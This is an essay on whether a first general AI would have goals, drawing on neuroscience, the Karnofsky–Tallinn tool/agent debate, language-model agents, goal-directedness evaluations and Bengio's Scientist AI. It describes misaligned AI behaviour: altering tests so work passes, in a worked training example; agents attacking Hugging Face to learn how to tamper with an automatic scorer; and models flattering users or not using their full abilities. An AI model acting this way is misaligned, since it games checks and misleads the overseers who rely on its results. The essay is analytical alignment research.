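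The patients do not show that a cortex could become intelligent without motivation, because they had decades of ordinary wants before the damage, during which they went to school, chose friends and learned trades. They also still had some motivation afterward, since the hypothalamus and brainstem still worked. Their cortex was not entirely normal either. In a 1989 study of eight patients with similar damage, Laplane's group found that the front of the cortex was less active than the rest. Intelligence tests also consist of short tasks with an examiner present, so we don't know how such patients would do on a problem that takes months.

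### Mice that starve and rats without a cortex

Animal experiments can separate the parts of the brain more precisely. In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine in the neurons that normally release it. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they barely moved and stopped eating. Without treatment, they starved at about four weeks old, even with food in the cage. They could still chew and swallow food put in their mouths. An injection of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, made them active within minutes, and they then ate more than normal mice.

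Dopamine also affects movement, so the mice might have wanted food but been unable to get to it. In 2005, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues tried to separate motivation from movement by giving some of the mice caffeine, which made them active without restoring their dopamine. They tested the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm, and concluded that mice can like food and learn where it is without dopamine, but need dopamine to seek it. This supports Hawkins more than Byrnes, since the mice learned something useful without acting on it. But what they learned was very simple, and the mice had already grown up with dopamine from daily injections.

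A rat can have strong wants without a cortex, the structure that Hawkins identifies with intelligence. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), by the neuroscientist Björn Merker, reviews experiments in which surgeons removed the cortex of rats soon after birth. These rats can grow up to eat, groom, play, swim and defend themselves much as other rats do. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, and the females can raise their young, though they do some of this clumsily. The rats even do as well as others on some learning tests.

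These rats are much worse at activities that prepare for the future. In their neuropsychology textbook, Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw report that rats without a cortex may carry food around but don't hoard it, and make some nest-building movements but don't complete a nest. The cortex seems necessary for connecting a present action to a later result.

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment in 1998 that supports this. They damaged a small area at the front of the cortex in rats, then taught the rats to press levers for food. The rats still wanted food in general, but when one food lost its value, they kept pressing the lever that had earned it, which means they acted from habit as the devaluation test defines it.

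The two kinds of damage suggest that goals in the mechanistic sense depend on both parts of the brain. The older structures make some outcomes matter, and the cortex represents which actions lead to them. A copy of the cortex alone would probably lack something that goals need. But an engineer could not remove the drives by deleting one part of the brain, because they are not all in one place. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied rats whose lower brainstems they had disconnected from everything above them. The rats swallowed sugar and spat out bitter liquids, but never looked for food and would have starved without tube feeding. So the lower brainstem alone can produce likes and dislikes, but it cannot make the animal search for what it likes.

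### Copying a trained cortex or only how it learns

"Copying the cortex" can mean scanning an adult's cortex with everything it has learned, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares to knowing the weights of a trained artificial network. It can also mean working out how the cortex learns and running that method from the beginning, without copying anyone's knowledge.

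An adult's trained cortex would contain a lot of information about what that adult wanted. The novelist's cortex would contain her memory of her daughter's face, the plot of her unfinished book and her reasons for writing it. It would probably contain values as well as facts. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in part of the frontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. Some of the neurons responded according to how much the monkey valued the juice on offer, regardless of which juice it was or where it appeared. Hawkins's map therefore seems to include some preferences by adulthood.

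It is less certain whether those preferences would still affect behavior. The cortex depends on deeper structures for much of its input and for staying awake, and a small injury to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. The makers of a partial emulation would have to replace these signals. If they succeeded, the best guess is that the emulation would behave like the patients with auto-activation deficit. It could reason and answer questions when prompted, including questions about what the novelist had wanted, but it would start little or nothing by itself.

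Stored preferences might also fade if the copy kept learning. A common model of reward learning updates the value of an action each time the learner tries it:

new V = V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value, r is the reward received, and α determines how fast the value changes. Suppose V starts at 1 and α is 0.1. If the emulation lacks the circuits that produce reward, r is always 0, and each experience reduces V by a tenth. After 20 experiences, V is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If cortical values work this way, a copied cortex would gradually stop caring about what it once valued. Its makers could prevent this by switching off learning, but it then couldn't form lasting memories, which would make it a poor candidate for general intelligence.

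Copying only the learning method would produce a blank cortex with no memories, preferences or goals. Its development would depend on what its makers showed it and whether they gave it a reward. If they gave it recorded data and no reward, it might become a predictor, as in Karnofsky's proposal to copy only the human prediction algorithm. It would learn to predict what people want just as it would learn to predict the weather. This version is the most likely to have no goals, but Byrnes's doubts about competence also matter most here, because it couldn't rely on anything a motivated person had already learned.

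If his doubts are justified, developers who wanted a more capable system would have a strong reason to add rewards. Byrnes expects them to do so and warns that a badly chosen reward could make the system indifferent to human welfare.

### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built through brain emulation might be easier to align with human values because its architecture would be like ours. The evidence above gives some reason to doubt this when the copy is incomplete. People might learn to reproduce human intelligence before they can reproduce human motives.

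This order is plausible because the cortex is fairly uniform, so researchers who understand one patch may understand most of it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small groups of cells with different jobs, and each may require separate study. Researchers trying to emulate a complete person could therefore discover how the cortex learns long before they could copy the circuits behind affection or guilt. Another developer could use that discovery to build a larger system with a reward for making money. That system would not inherit human motives, and it might not have the goals its makers intended either.

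Machine learning could cause a similar problem within an emulation project. When researchers lack measurements, they can adjust a model until it performs well. One group used the fly's wiring diagram to build a model of its visual system with about 45,000 neurons, then trained the neurons' unknown properties so that the model detected movement in film clips. This is reasonable for studying vision, since researchers can run other experiments to check whether the model's neurons respond like real ones. In a human emulation, the missing pieces might include how connections change over months, and researchers would have much less data for checking them. A model could behave like the novelist for 30 seconds but learn from experience in a way that no human does. Its goals might then start out as hers and slowly become different, and a short test would not reveal this.

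The risk depends on how useful partial knowledge of the brain would be to AI developers. They have made rapid progress without it, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Wiring diagrams could also help fill in the missing knowledge of what makes people care about one another. A whole-brain scan includes the hypothalamus as well as the cortex, and although the wiring alone wouldn't show which cells are responsible, it could help researchers decide which ones to study.

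## Does a predictor without goals stay that way in use?

A copied cortex that received data but no reward might become a predictor, and so might a neural network that learned only to continue text. But people build predictors to act on their answers, and often connect them to other software. In a phone call and a series of emails in May and June 2011, Holden Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn argued about what would follow from this.

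### The Google Maps AGI

Karnofsky asked why an AI that could calculate the results of different actions would have to act on those results, when its makers could have it report them instead. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a powerful system might seize resources to work out an answer or check it.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect this. Computers overtook people at arithmetic as soon as people programmed them to do it, without rewriting their own code or deciding to get more hardware. He expected the same of a computer running the human prediction algorithm, and compared it to Google Maps. A user enters a destination, looks at the suggested route, adds a condition such as a preferred road, and gets a new route, but the program does not drive the car. Karnofsky and Tallinn came to call this system the "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

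On 18 May, Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. In words, its steps are:

1. Work out what the user wants, and express it as a utility function that gives every outcome a score.
2. Take the first action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data.
4. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the highest so far, store the action and its score.
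6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other action on the list.
7. Show the user the stored action, with predictions of its consequences.

Suppose a mayor asks how to shorten car journeys. The program predicts that, of the options on its list, a bus lane would save 3 minutes, a road toll 8 and a new bridge 5. It stores the bus lane first, replaces it with the toll because it would save more time, keeps the toll after checking the bridge, and displays the toll. Karnofsky thought that only step 3 would require abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

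This program has something like a goal. It ranks actions by their expected outcomes, as a chess engine does, and it would recommend different actions if the mayor asked for longer journeys. But the ranking only determines what appears on the screen. The program does not choose what to display based on how it would affect the mayor, so if she ignored the advice, nothing in the code would make it try more persuasive wording.

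### Tallinn's outer loop

Tallinn considered a predictor without goals unstable because it would be easy to add a "master" program that acted on its answers. He imagined one that repeatedly queried the predictor about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Two changes would turn Karnofsky's program into an agent. Step 7 would carry out the best action instead of displaying it, and a loop would add the results to the data and start again. If the toll saves only 2 minutes, the next pass might raise the toll or close a road. The whole system would then change its behaviour when the route to the outcome changes, so it would be goal-directed in the mechanistic sense. If the loop runs for years, the system would also have a long-term aim.

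Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be easy. He was more worried about a person using the predictor to take over the world, and he doubted that reasonable people would let such a system act by itself. He wrote that connecting a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting. Robotaxis have since made that kind of connection routine. Tallinn expected competition to encourage people to add the loop, because a team that wanted the most powerful system would try to reduce the time the system spent waiting for a person.

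He also worried about what the prediction function would do internally. He asked how a predictor would handle a very hard question, such as whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It would need powerful subsystems that worked towards an answer, and he asked what would stop these from having harmful side effects. He called the prediction function "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. Karnofsky answered that prediction is just calculation, and that people can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it.

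Who is right depends on the predictor. A program that applies a fixed formula to fixed data makes no choices, but one that could settle an open question in mathematics would have to choose which ideas to try. This search would be directed at an outcome, even if that outcome were only a finished proof. The search becomes dangerous in Tallinn's sense if its options include actions outside the calculation, such as getting more computers. An engineer who wrote the search can restrict its options, but someone who obtained the predictor through evolution or training may not know what those options are.

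On 24 June, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as 99% confidence that three claims were all true: the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but captured his main intuitions. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% based only on how many things had to be true, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. If the claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7% for all three to reach 99%. At 80% each, the probability of all three would be only 51%. Tallinn's figure is not the probability that a given predictor would remain without goals, because one of the claims is about which type of AI comes first.

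### Can a powerful AI be just a tool?

Karnofsky developed the idea in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought it a category error to say that a tool wants something, and saw no reason to expect one to deceive its user. Some people had objected that a tool might have to act to collect data. He replied that it would treat its data as fixed and could recommend collecting more.

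This works if a programmer can find the point where calculation ends and action begins. Karnofsky acknowledged that some routes to general AI, such as a "black box" emulation of a human mind, may not allow this. The exception is important because evolved and trained networks can also be black boxes. Disconnecting an evolved creature's muscles would stop it from moving, but would not make it report its plans honestly.

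Eliezer Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 that a tool is much easier to describe in English than to specify as a program. One difficulty is that no program can check all possible actions, so a planner needs methods for choosing which plans to consider. Its recommendation will depend on those methods as well as on what the user wants.

He also doubted that a copy of the human prediction algorithm would be enough. People needed decades of mathematics and programming to write a program that solves any position of a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. Nobody can find such solutions by intuition. People had to understand the puzzle and write a program that works differently from their own brains. So a tool that was better than humanity at such problems would also have to do original research and write programs.

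His most important point about goals is that a tool can act in a goal-directed way in the final step, when it explains its answer. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People may be unable to verify that the protein will work, and the full calculation may be far too long to read, so the tool has to select what to tell them. It could select the explanation that would make the user's beliefs most accurate, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on someone's mind, which is goal-directed behaviour. If it selected whatever explanation made the user happiest, it would have a reason to manipulate people.

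This objection is strong against a tool that optimises its explanations. It is weaker against one that only outputs a probability, though people may find such a tool less useful because they have to trust its answer without an explanation.

### Does imitating a person require having that person's goals?

A predictor could also be useful without searching for the best action. It could predict what a capable person would do, and a machine could then do it. Rohin Shah, discussing arguments for goal-directed AI in 2019, gave imitation as an example of how an AI could act without being goal-directed. Several commenters questioned this.

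One reader argued that an imitator would have to become goal-directed to cope with new situations. Suppose a program has watched a nurse drive to her hospital every day for a year, and one morning the usual road is closed. Repeating her old routes would be no use, so to predict her new one, the program has to work out where she is going and which other roads lead there. This seems to be the same planning that the nurse does.

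Shah replied that an imitator relates to the goal differently. An assistant that pursues a goal because its user does, and switches when the user switches, is really directed at whatever the user wants. He expected such an assistant to have fewer of the subgoals that usually make goal-directed systems dangerous, such as avoiding shutdown. Another participant added that a more capable Maria would get better at achieving her aims, while a more capable imitator would only get better at predicting Maria as she is.

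Another question was whether the imitator keeps learning. If its training ended while Maria worked at the hospital, it might keep driving there after she changed jobs. Shah agreed, and said he had mainly imagined a system that keeps learning from the person. Such a system might also check with her before doing something she had never done. Without that ability, he thought, an imitator that found an unfamiliar resource might take it, leave it alone or even burn it.

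A person's mistakes can help show whether a program shares their goal or only predicts what they will do. Suppose Maria is driving to a hospital and always forgets that a bridge on her route closes on Sundays. On a Sunday, a program that shared her goal and knew about the closure would avoid the bridge, but an accurate predictor would forecast that she drives to it and turns back. The predictor can therefore contain a plan for reaching the hospital without pursuing that goal itself.

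The objection still has some force when a machine acts on the predictions. A car that did whatever the program expected of Maria would drive to the hospital and go around most obstacles. It would copy her goal along with her mistakes. So a predictor can remain without goals of its own while the system that contains it pursues one.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Language models provide a real test of these arguments, because developers start with a predictor and turn it into an agent in several steps.

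In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text. To write, it adds a predicted word to the text, then predicts the next one. Hägele and colleagues describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Each word affects the next, but training has not taught the model to choose words based on where they will lead the text.

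Goals can enter even here, because people with goals wrote the text. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that an AI could pick up human traits such as self-preservation through imitation alone. At this stage, such goals belong mostly to the characters in the text and change with the prompt.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its own answers. This makes it write as a fairly consistent character, a helpful assistant. The user's request gives it a temporary goal. Training may also add a lasting goal that nobody intended, such as flattering people, since flattering answers can earn good ratings.

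The next step is to give the model tools and an outer loop. Ordinary software looks for commands in the model's output, runs them, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This setup is very close to Tallinn's master program. It differs mainly in that the goal is usually a sentence in the prompt rather than an explicit utility function, and the model selects the actions itself.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil argued that what an agent does must depend on its own history, the actions available to it and its surroundings. They concluded that the language models of the time did not qualify as agents, but suggested that adding an agent architecture and modules for using tools might change that. On this view, the agent is the whole system. Anyone can remove a goal that exists only in the prompt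 by deleting the sentence that states it or stopping the loop that runs the model.

Reinforcement learning makes a more permanent change. The model attempts many tasks inside the loop, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Suppose a programming model repairs the faulty program in 99% of its attempts and alters the test in the other 1%. Repairs pass the test 30% of the time, and altering the test always works. If each round of training makes each method more or less common in proportion to its success, the odds of altering the test rise by a factor of 1/0.3 per round:

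odds after four rounds = (1/99) × (1/0.3)⁴ ≈ 1.25

The model now alters the test in about 55% of its attempts. The numbers and the training rule are invented and simplified. The model may have acquired a habit of altering tests or a goal of passing them. Developers could find out which by locking the test file. A model with only the habit would fail, while one with the goal would look for another way to pass.

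A learned goal seems most likely to form during reinforcement learning, because this training rewards outcomes instead of resemblance to human text. Reinforcement learning also produced the planning that researchers found inside Sokoban-playing networks. Because the training changes the weights, deleting the prompt does not undo its effects.

### How hard do language models try?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

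GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random tower averages 15 cm. Suppose a model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its ability, but actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

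The model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement of a 10 cm block had a typical error of 1 cm. Averaging 25 measurements would reduce the error to 0.2 cm. The researchers first had each model do nothing but measure, to find out how accurately it could. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with that accuracy and compared them with the model's real towers.

Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

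Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

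The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. They also ranked similarly in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. But persistence can be misleading, because weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block repeatedly, which is closer to habit than to determination.

These results are evidence about how firmly models pursued assigned goals. Everitt and colleagues did not measure other goals, such as giving short answers, that might have competed with the block task. They also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because those models often invented the software's replies. The models they tested are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones much more heavily to complete long tasks.

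*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also addresses the problem of telling a lack of ability from a lack of effort. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings without changing the task's difficulty, and the agent still performed well. It also handled tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The study combines these tests with probes of the agent's internal activity, which could help show whether the agent represents its goal or only behaves as if it did.

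### Do models lose track of their goals on long tasks?

An agent that works for hours has to keep its behaviour directed at the same outcome. The "Hot Mess" experiments suggest this is difficult, since the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

Differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain why errors are less consistent on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question and found that attempts with more reasoning than usual had much less consistent errors than shorter ones, though their accuracy was similar. But long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, most models' errors became slightly more consistent.

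In another experiment relevant to the argument about imitation, they trained networks of different sizes to predict the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network then followed its own predictions, using each new position to predict the next step. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but consistent errors shrank faster with size than random ones did. The networks seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. So a network trained only to predict a goal-seeking process behaved like an unreliable version of that process when it ran in a loop.

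The researchers argue that we should not expect AI systems to become optimisers without considerable effort, because optimisers make up a tiny share of all possible dynamical systems. Their rarity is weak evidence for this, since training does not pick systems at random. Systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare, yet training finds them easily.

An outer loop can also reduce inconsistency without changing the model. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If the variance is 0.16 and the squared bias is 0.04, inconsistency accounts for 80% of the error. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.01, so inconsistency then accounts for 20%. This is less practical for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo an action and try again.

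When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently in nearly every attempt. This is evidence against a stable aim of survival in that model, at least in that setting. But most of their tasks had a clear right answer, and they did not think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. Where training has done so, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Their most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

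### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has proposed developing the predictor without turning it into an agent. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions according to how probable each theory is:

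P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to check what other AI agents propose to do. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 1% chance that an action will cause serious harm. Another has a probability of 10% and implies a 40% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4.9%. If the users had set a limit of 1%, the system would block the action, even though the risk under the more probable theory is within that limit.

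Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

The plan for Scientist AI includes several measures to keep goals from forming. Its score in training does not depend on what happens in the world after it gives an answer. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could otherwise learn to make its forecasts come true. For example, if it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Scientist AI can also answer questions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence, though these forecasts may be wrong about the real world if people act on them. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

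Scientist AI would also be trained differently from a language model, on data that distinguishes the fact that somebody made a claim from whether the claim is true. Users could then ask what is true instead of what a person would say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that a predictor trained this way can predict agents without being an agent itself. This is essentially Shah's position on imitation, combined with a training method designed to make it true.

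Training might still produce a hidden agent inside the predictor, which was Tallinn's worry about the prediction function. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that this is unlikely because agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors. As with the similar argument about optimisers, their rarity is weak evidence unless we know which predictors training tends to find. A better reason to think a hidden agent is unlikely is that training never rewards influence over the world. But the mathematical guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit, and any real system would be an approximation.

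The main objection is that people could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent and have strong reasons to do so. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out its answer and keep telling it what happened. They would rely on technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent this. The interviewer Rob Wiblin says the biggest practical objection is that "the world wants agents". An AI that only answers questions leaves most of the work to people, so a company that needs its software written or its accounts kept may prefer a less honest system that does the work itself.

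Bengio now believes that developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and Wiblin notes that some think it may arrive too late to matter because other systems are advancing so quickly. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that it would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Even if the predictor's forecasts were honest, someone would still have to choose the agent's goal. The predictor could forecast that a plan to maximise profits would injure people, but this would help only if those in charge had told the agent to avoid injuries or were prepared to stop it.

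## What do these routes suggest about the first general AI?

Somebody might build the first general AI through simulated evolution or brain emulation. Even if nobody does, these routes could help forecast what it will be like, because they are evidence about what intelligence is like. For example, if selection favours planning in worlds full of unfamiliar problems, gradient descent may too.

### How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

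Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with their assumptions, because running 10^25 neurons for a billion years would take 3 × 10^41 operations even at one operation per neuron per second.

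The best-known later estimate comes from forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used six comparisons with biology to estimate the computing needed to train an AI that would transform the world. One of them, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that animals have done, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives her figure as 10^41 operations. Forty million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, would take about 80 billion years to do that many, nearly six times the age of the universe.

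Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure by a different method. They estimated how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. An earlier estimate of this kind used the theoretical minimum energy for a computation, which gives a very high ceiling. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed instead that living things compute about as efficiently as a human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40 operations, or as a whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. They call their work a draft, but it is reassuring that a different method gives a similar answer.

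Other estimates are much further apart. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists one of 10^60 operations, for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. It also lists a criticism in the other direction from Marius Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would give the evolution anchor a weight of only 3%.

These figures describe what nature did, and engineers could do it with less computation. If a one-hour test could replace a 20-year generation, the search would run about 175,000 times faster. Shulman and Bostrom considered reductions of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would lower Cotra's figure to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 operations. The 40 million chips would need about 800,000 years for 10^36 operations and eight years for 10^31, while a single chip could do 10^16 in ten seconds. Such a wide range makes it hard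 to rule the route out, although Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the reduction would be large enough.

### Does our existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

The estimates also assume that simulating evolution once would produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Simulating one planet would probably be enough in the first case but would almost certainly fail in the second.

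Every evolved civilisation will find evolution in its past, whether evolving intelligence is easy or hard, so our own existence doesn't show that it is easy. This is an observation-selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer will see.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that your room is one of the first ten.

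The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random person from among those who exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails:

P(heads | room 1 to 10) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Before you look at your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

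The argument about evolution depends heavily on the choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because in either case all observers find themselves on a planet where it evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of about 10^1000. Even if other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who accepted this assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not that hard. Shulman and Bostrom accept that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

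People who prefer the self-sampling assumption need other evidence. They can use the intelligence of octopuses and crows, because human observers would exist even if those animals had never evolved. If complex learning and tool use required extraordinary luck, we should not expect to find them in several separate lineages. However, all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so neurons might have been the lucky step.

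The timing of evolution also helps. Suppose intelligence requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Among the planets where all n steps happen anyway, the share that finish within a fraction f of the available time is

share = fⁿ

The Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and humans appeared with about 1.1 billion left, so f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of successful planets would have finished the steps as early as ours did. With a thousand steps, the share would be about 1 in 10^97. This is good evidence against a very large number of hard steps, but it does not rule out a few. Under the same model, at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

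If luck was important, it probably came early, perhaps with the first cells or the first neurons. Engineers who start with artificial neurons may not need the same luck. The evidence moderately supports the idea that machine intelligence is feasible, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to repeat evolution.

### Will brain emulation arrive in time?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an April 2026 assessment, concludes that it probably won't. Its author expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Without help from such an AI, human brain emulation would arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest.

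This date comes largely from the researcher Max Schons. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he guessed that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s. A human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both guesses assume researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. He said the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

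According to the April assessment, just scanning a human brain with one of today's electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 years and cost about $100 billion. Another method makes the tissue swell so that its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. With faster optics, which researchers have not yet combined with the necessary resolution, this method might take 16,000 microscopes one year and cost about $4 billion.

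Researchers would also have to learn how connections change with experience. Current methods destroy the tissue as they image it, so nobody can image the same connections twice at full resolution. Most plans for emulation leave these changes out, so the resulting model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so even the emulation that Schons expects in the late 2040s might not qualify.

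A general AI of some other kind could speed up the work, but the assessment's estimate is that emulation would still take about a year after that AI arrived. Neurons need one to three months to mature in the laboratory before experiments can begin, and researchers would have to test the whole process on mice before they destroyed a human brain. The emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. A 2,000-hour working year would cost $40 million to $160 million, though the emulation might think up to five times as fast as a person.

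The author calls these calculations rough and used the AI model Claude extensively to make them. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because emulation could take a hundredth of the estimated resources and still arrive too late to be the first general AI.

A partial emulation might come sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would mainly help ordinary AI, because extracting some of the brain's abilities is easier than copying a whole person. On this view, brain research might give the first general AI a useful learning method without supplying its motives. The April assessment estimates that this contribution would be small, with $100 million of spending on emulation bringing general AI forward by only about a day.

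### The route that leads in 2026

In October 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI systems are large neural networks that developers train first on text and then by reinforcement learning. This route avoids the main difficulties of the other two. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce language and mathematics, starting from animals that had neither, while a network trained on text starts with the written results. It also doesn't need a scan of anyone's brain, because the text records a great deal of what people know and how they reason.

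Cotra's report gives reason to be cautious about forecasting this route from biology. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, credits her with anticipating the current boom and the importance of larger models, but considers her central forecast of general AI in the 2050s no longer plausible. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, arguing that estimating the computing needed for general AI was the hard part of the task and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

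According to Astral Codex Ten, most current forecasts of general AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. People who give much later dates mostly expect current methods to fail. If they are right, simulated evolution and brain emulation would have more time to catch up, so the chance that either will come first depends heavily on whether trained networks stop improving.

### A weighted estimate

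We can combine the routes by multiplying the probability of each by the chance that it would produce a goal-directed system:

P(goal-directed) = Σ P(route) × P(goal-directed | route)

The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works. They concern goals in the mechanistic sense.

| Route to the first general AI | Probability of route | Chance of being goal-directed | Contribution |
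|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Partial emulation | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Trained network | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **70.9%** |

The total is about 71%. If we decided that evolved programs would mostly be collections of habits, and cut their chance of being goal-directed from 90% to 30%, the total would fall by only 3 points, to about 68%. If we instead cut the figure for trained networks by half as much, from 70% to 40%, the total would fall by 27 points, to about 44%.

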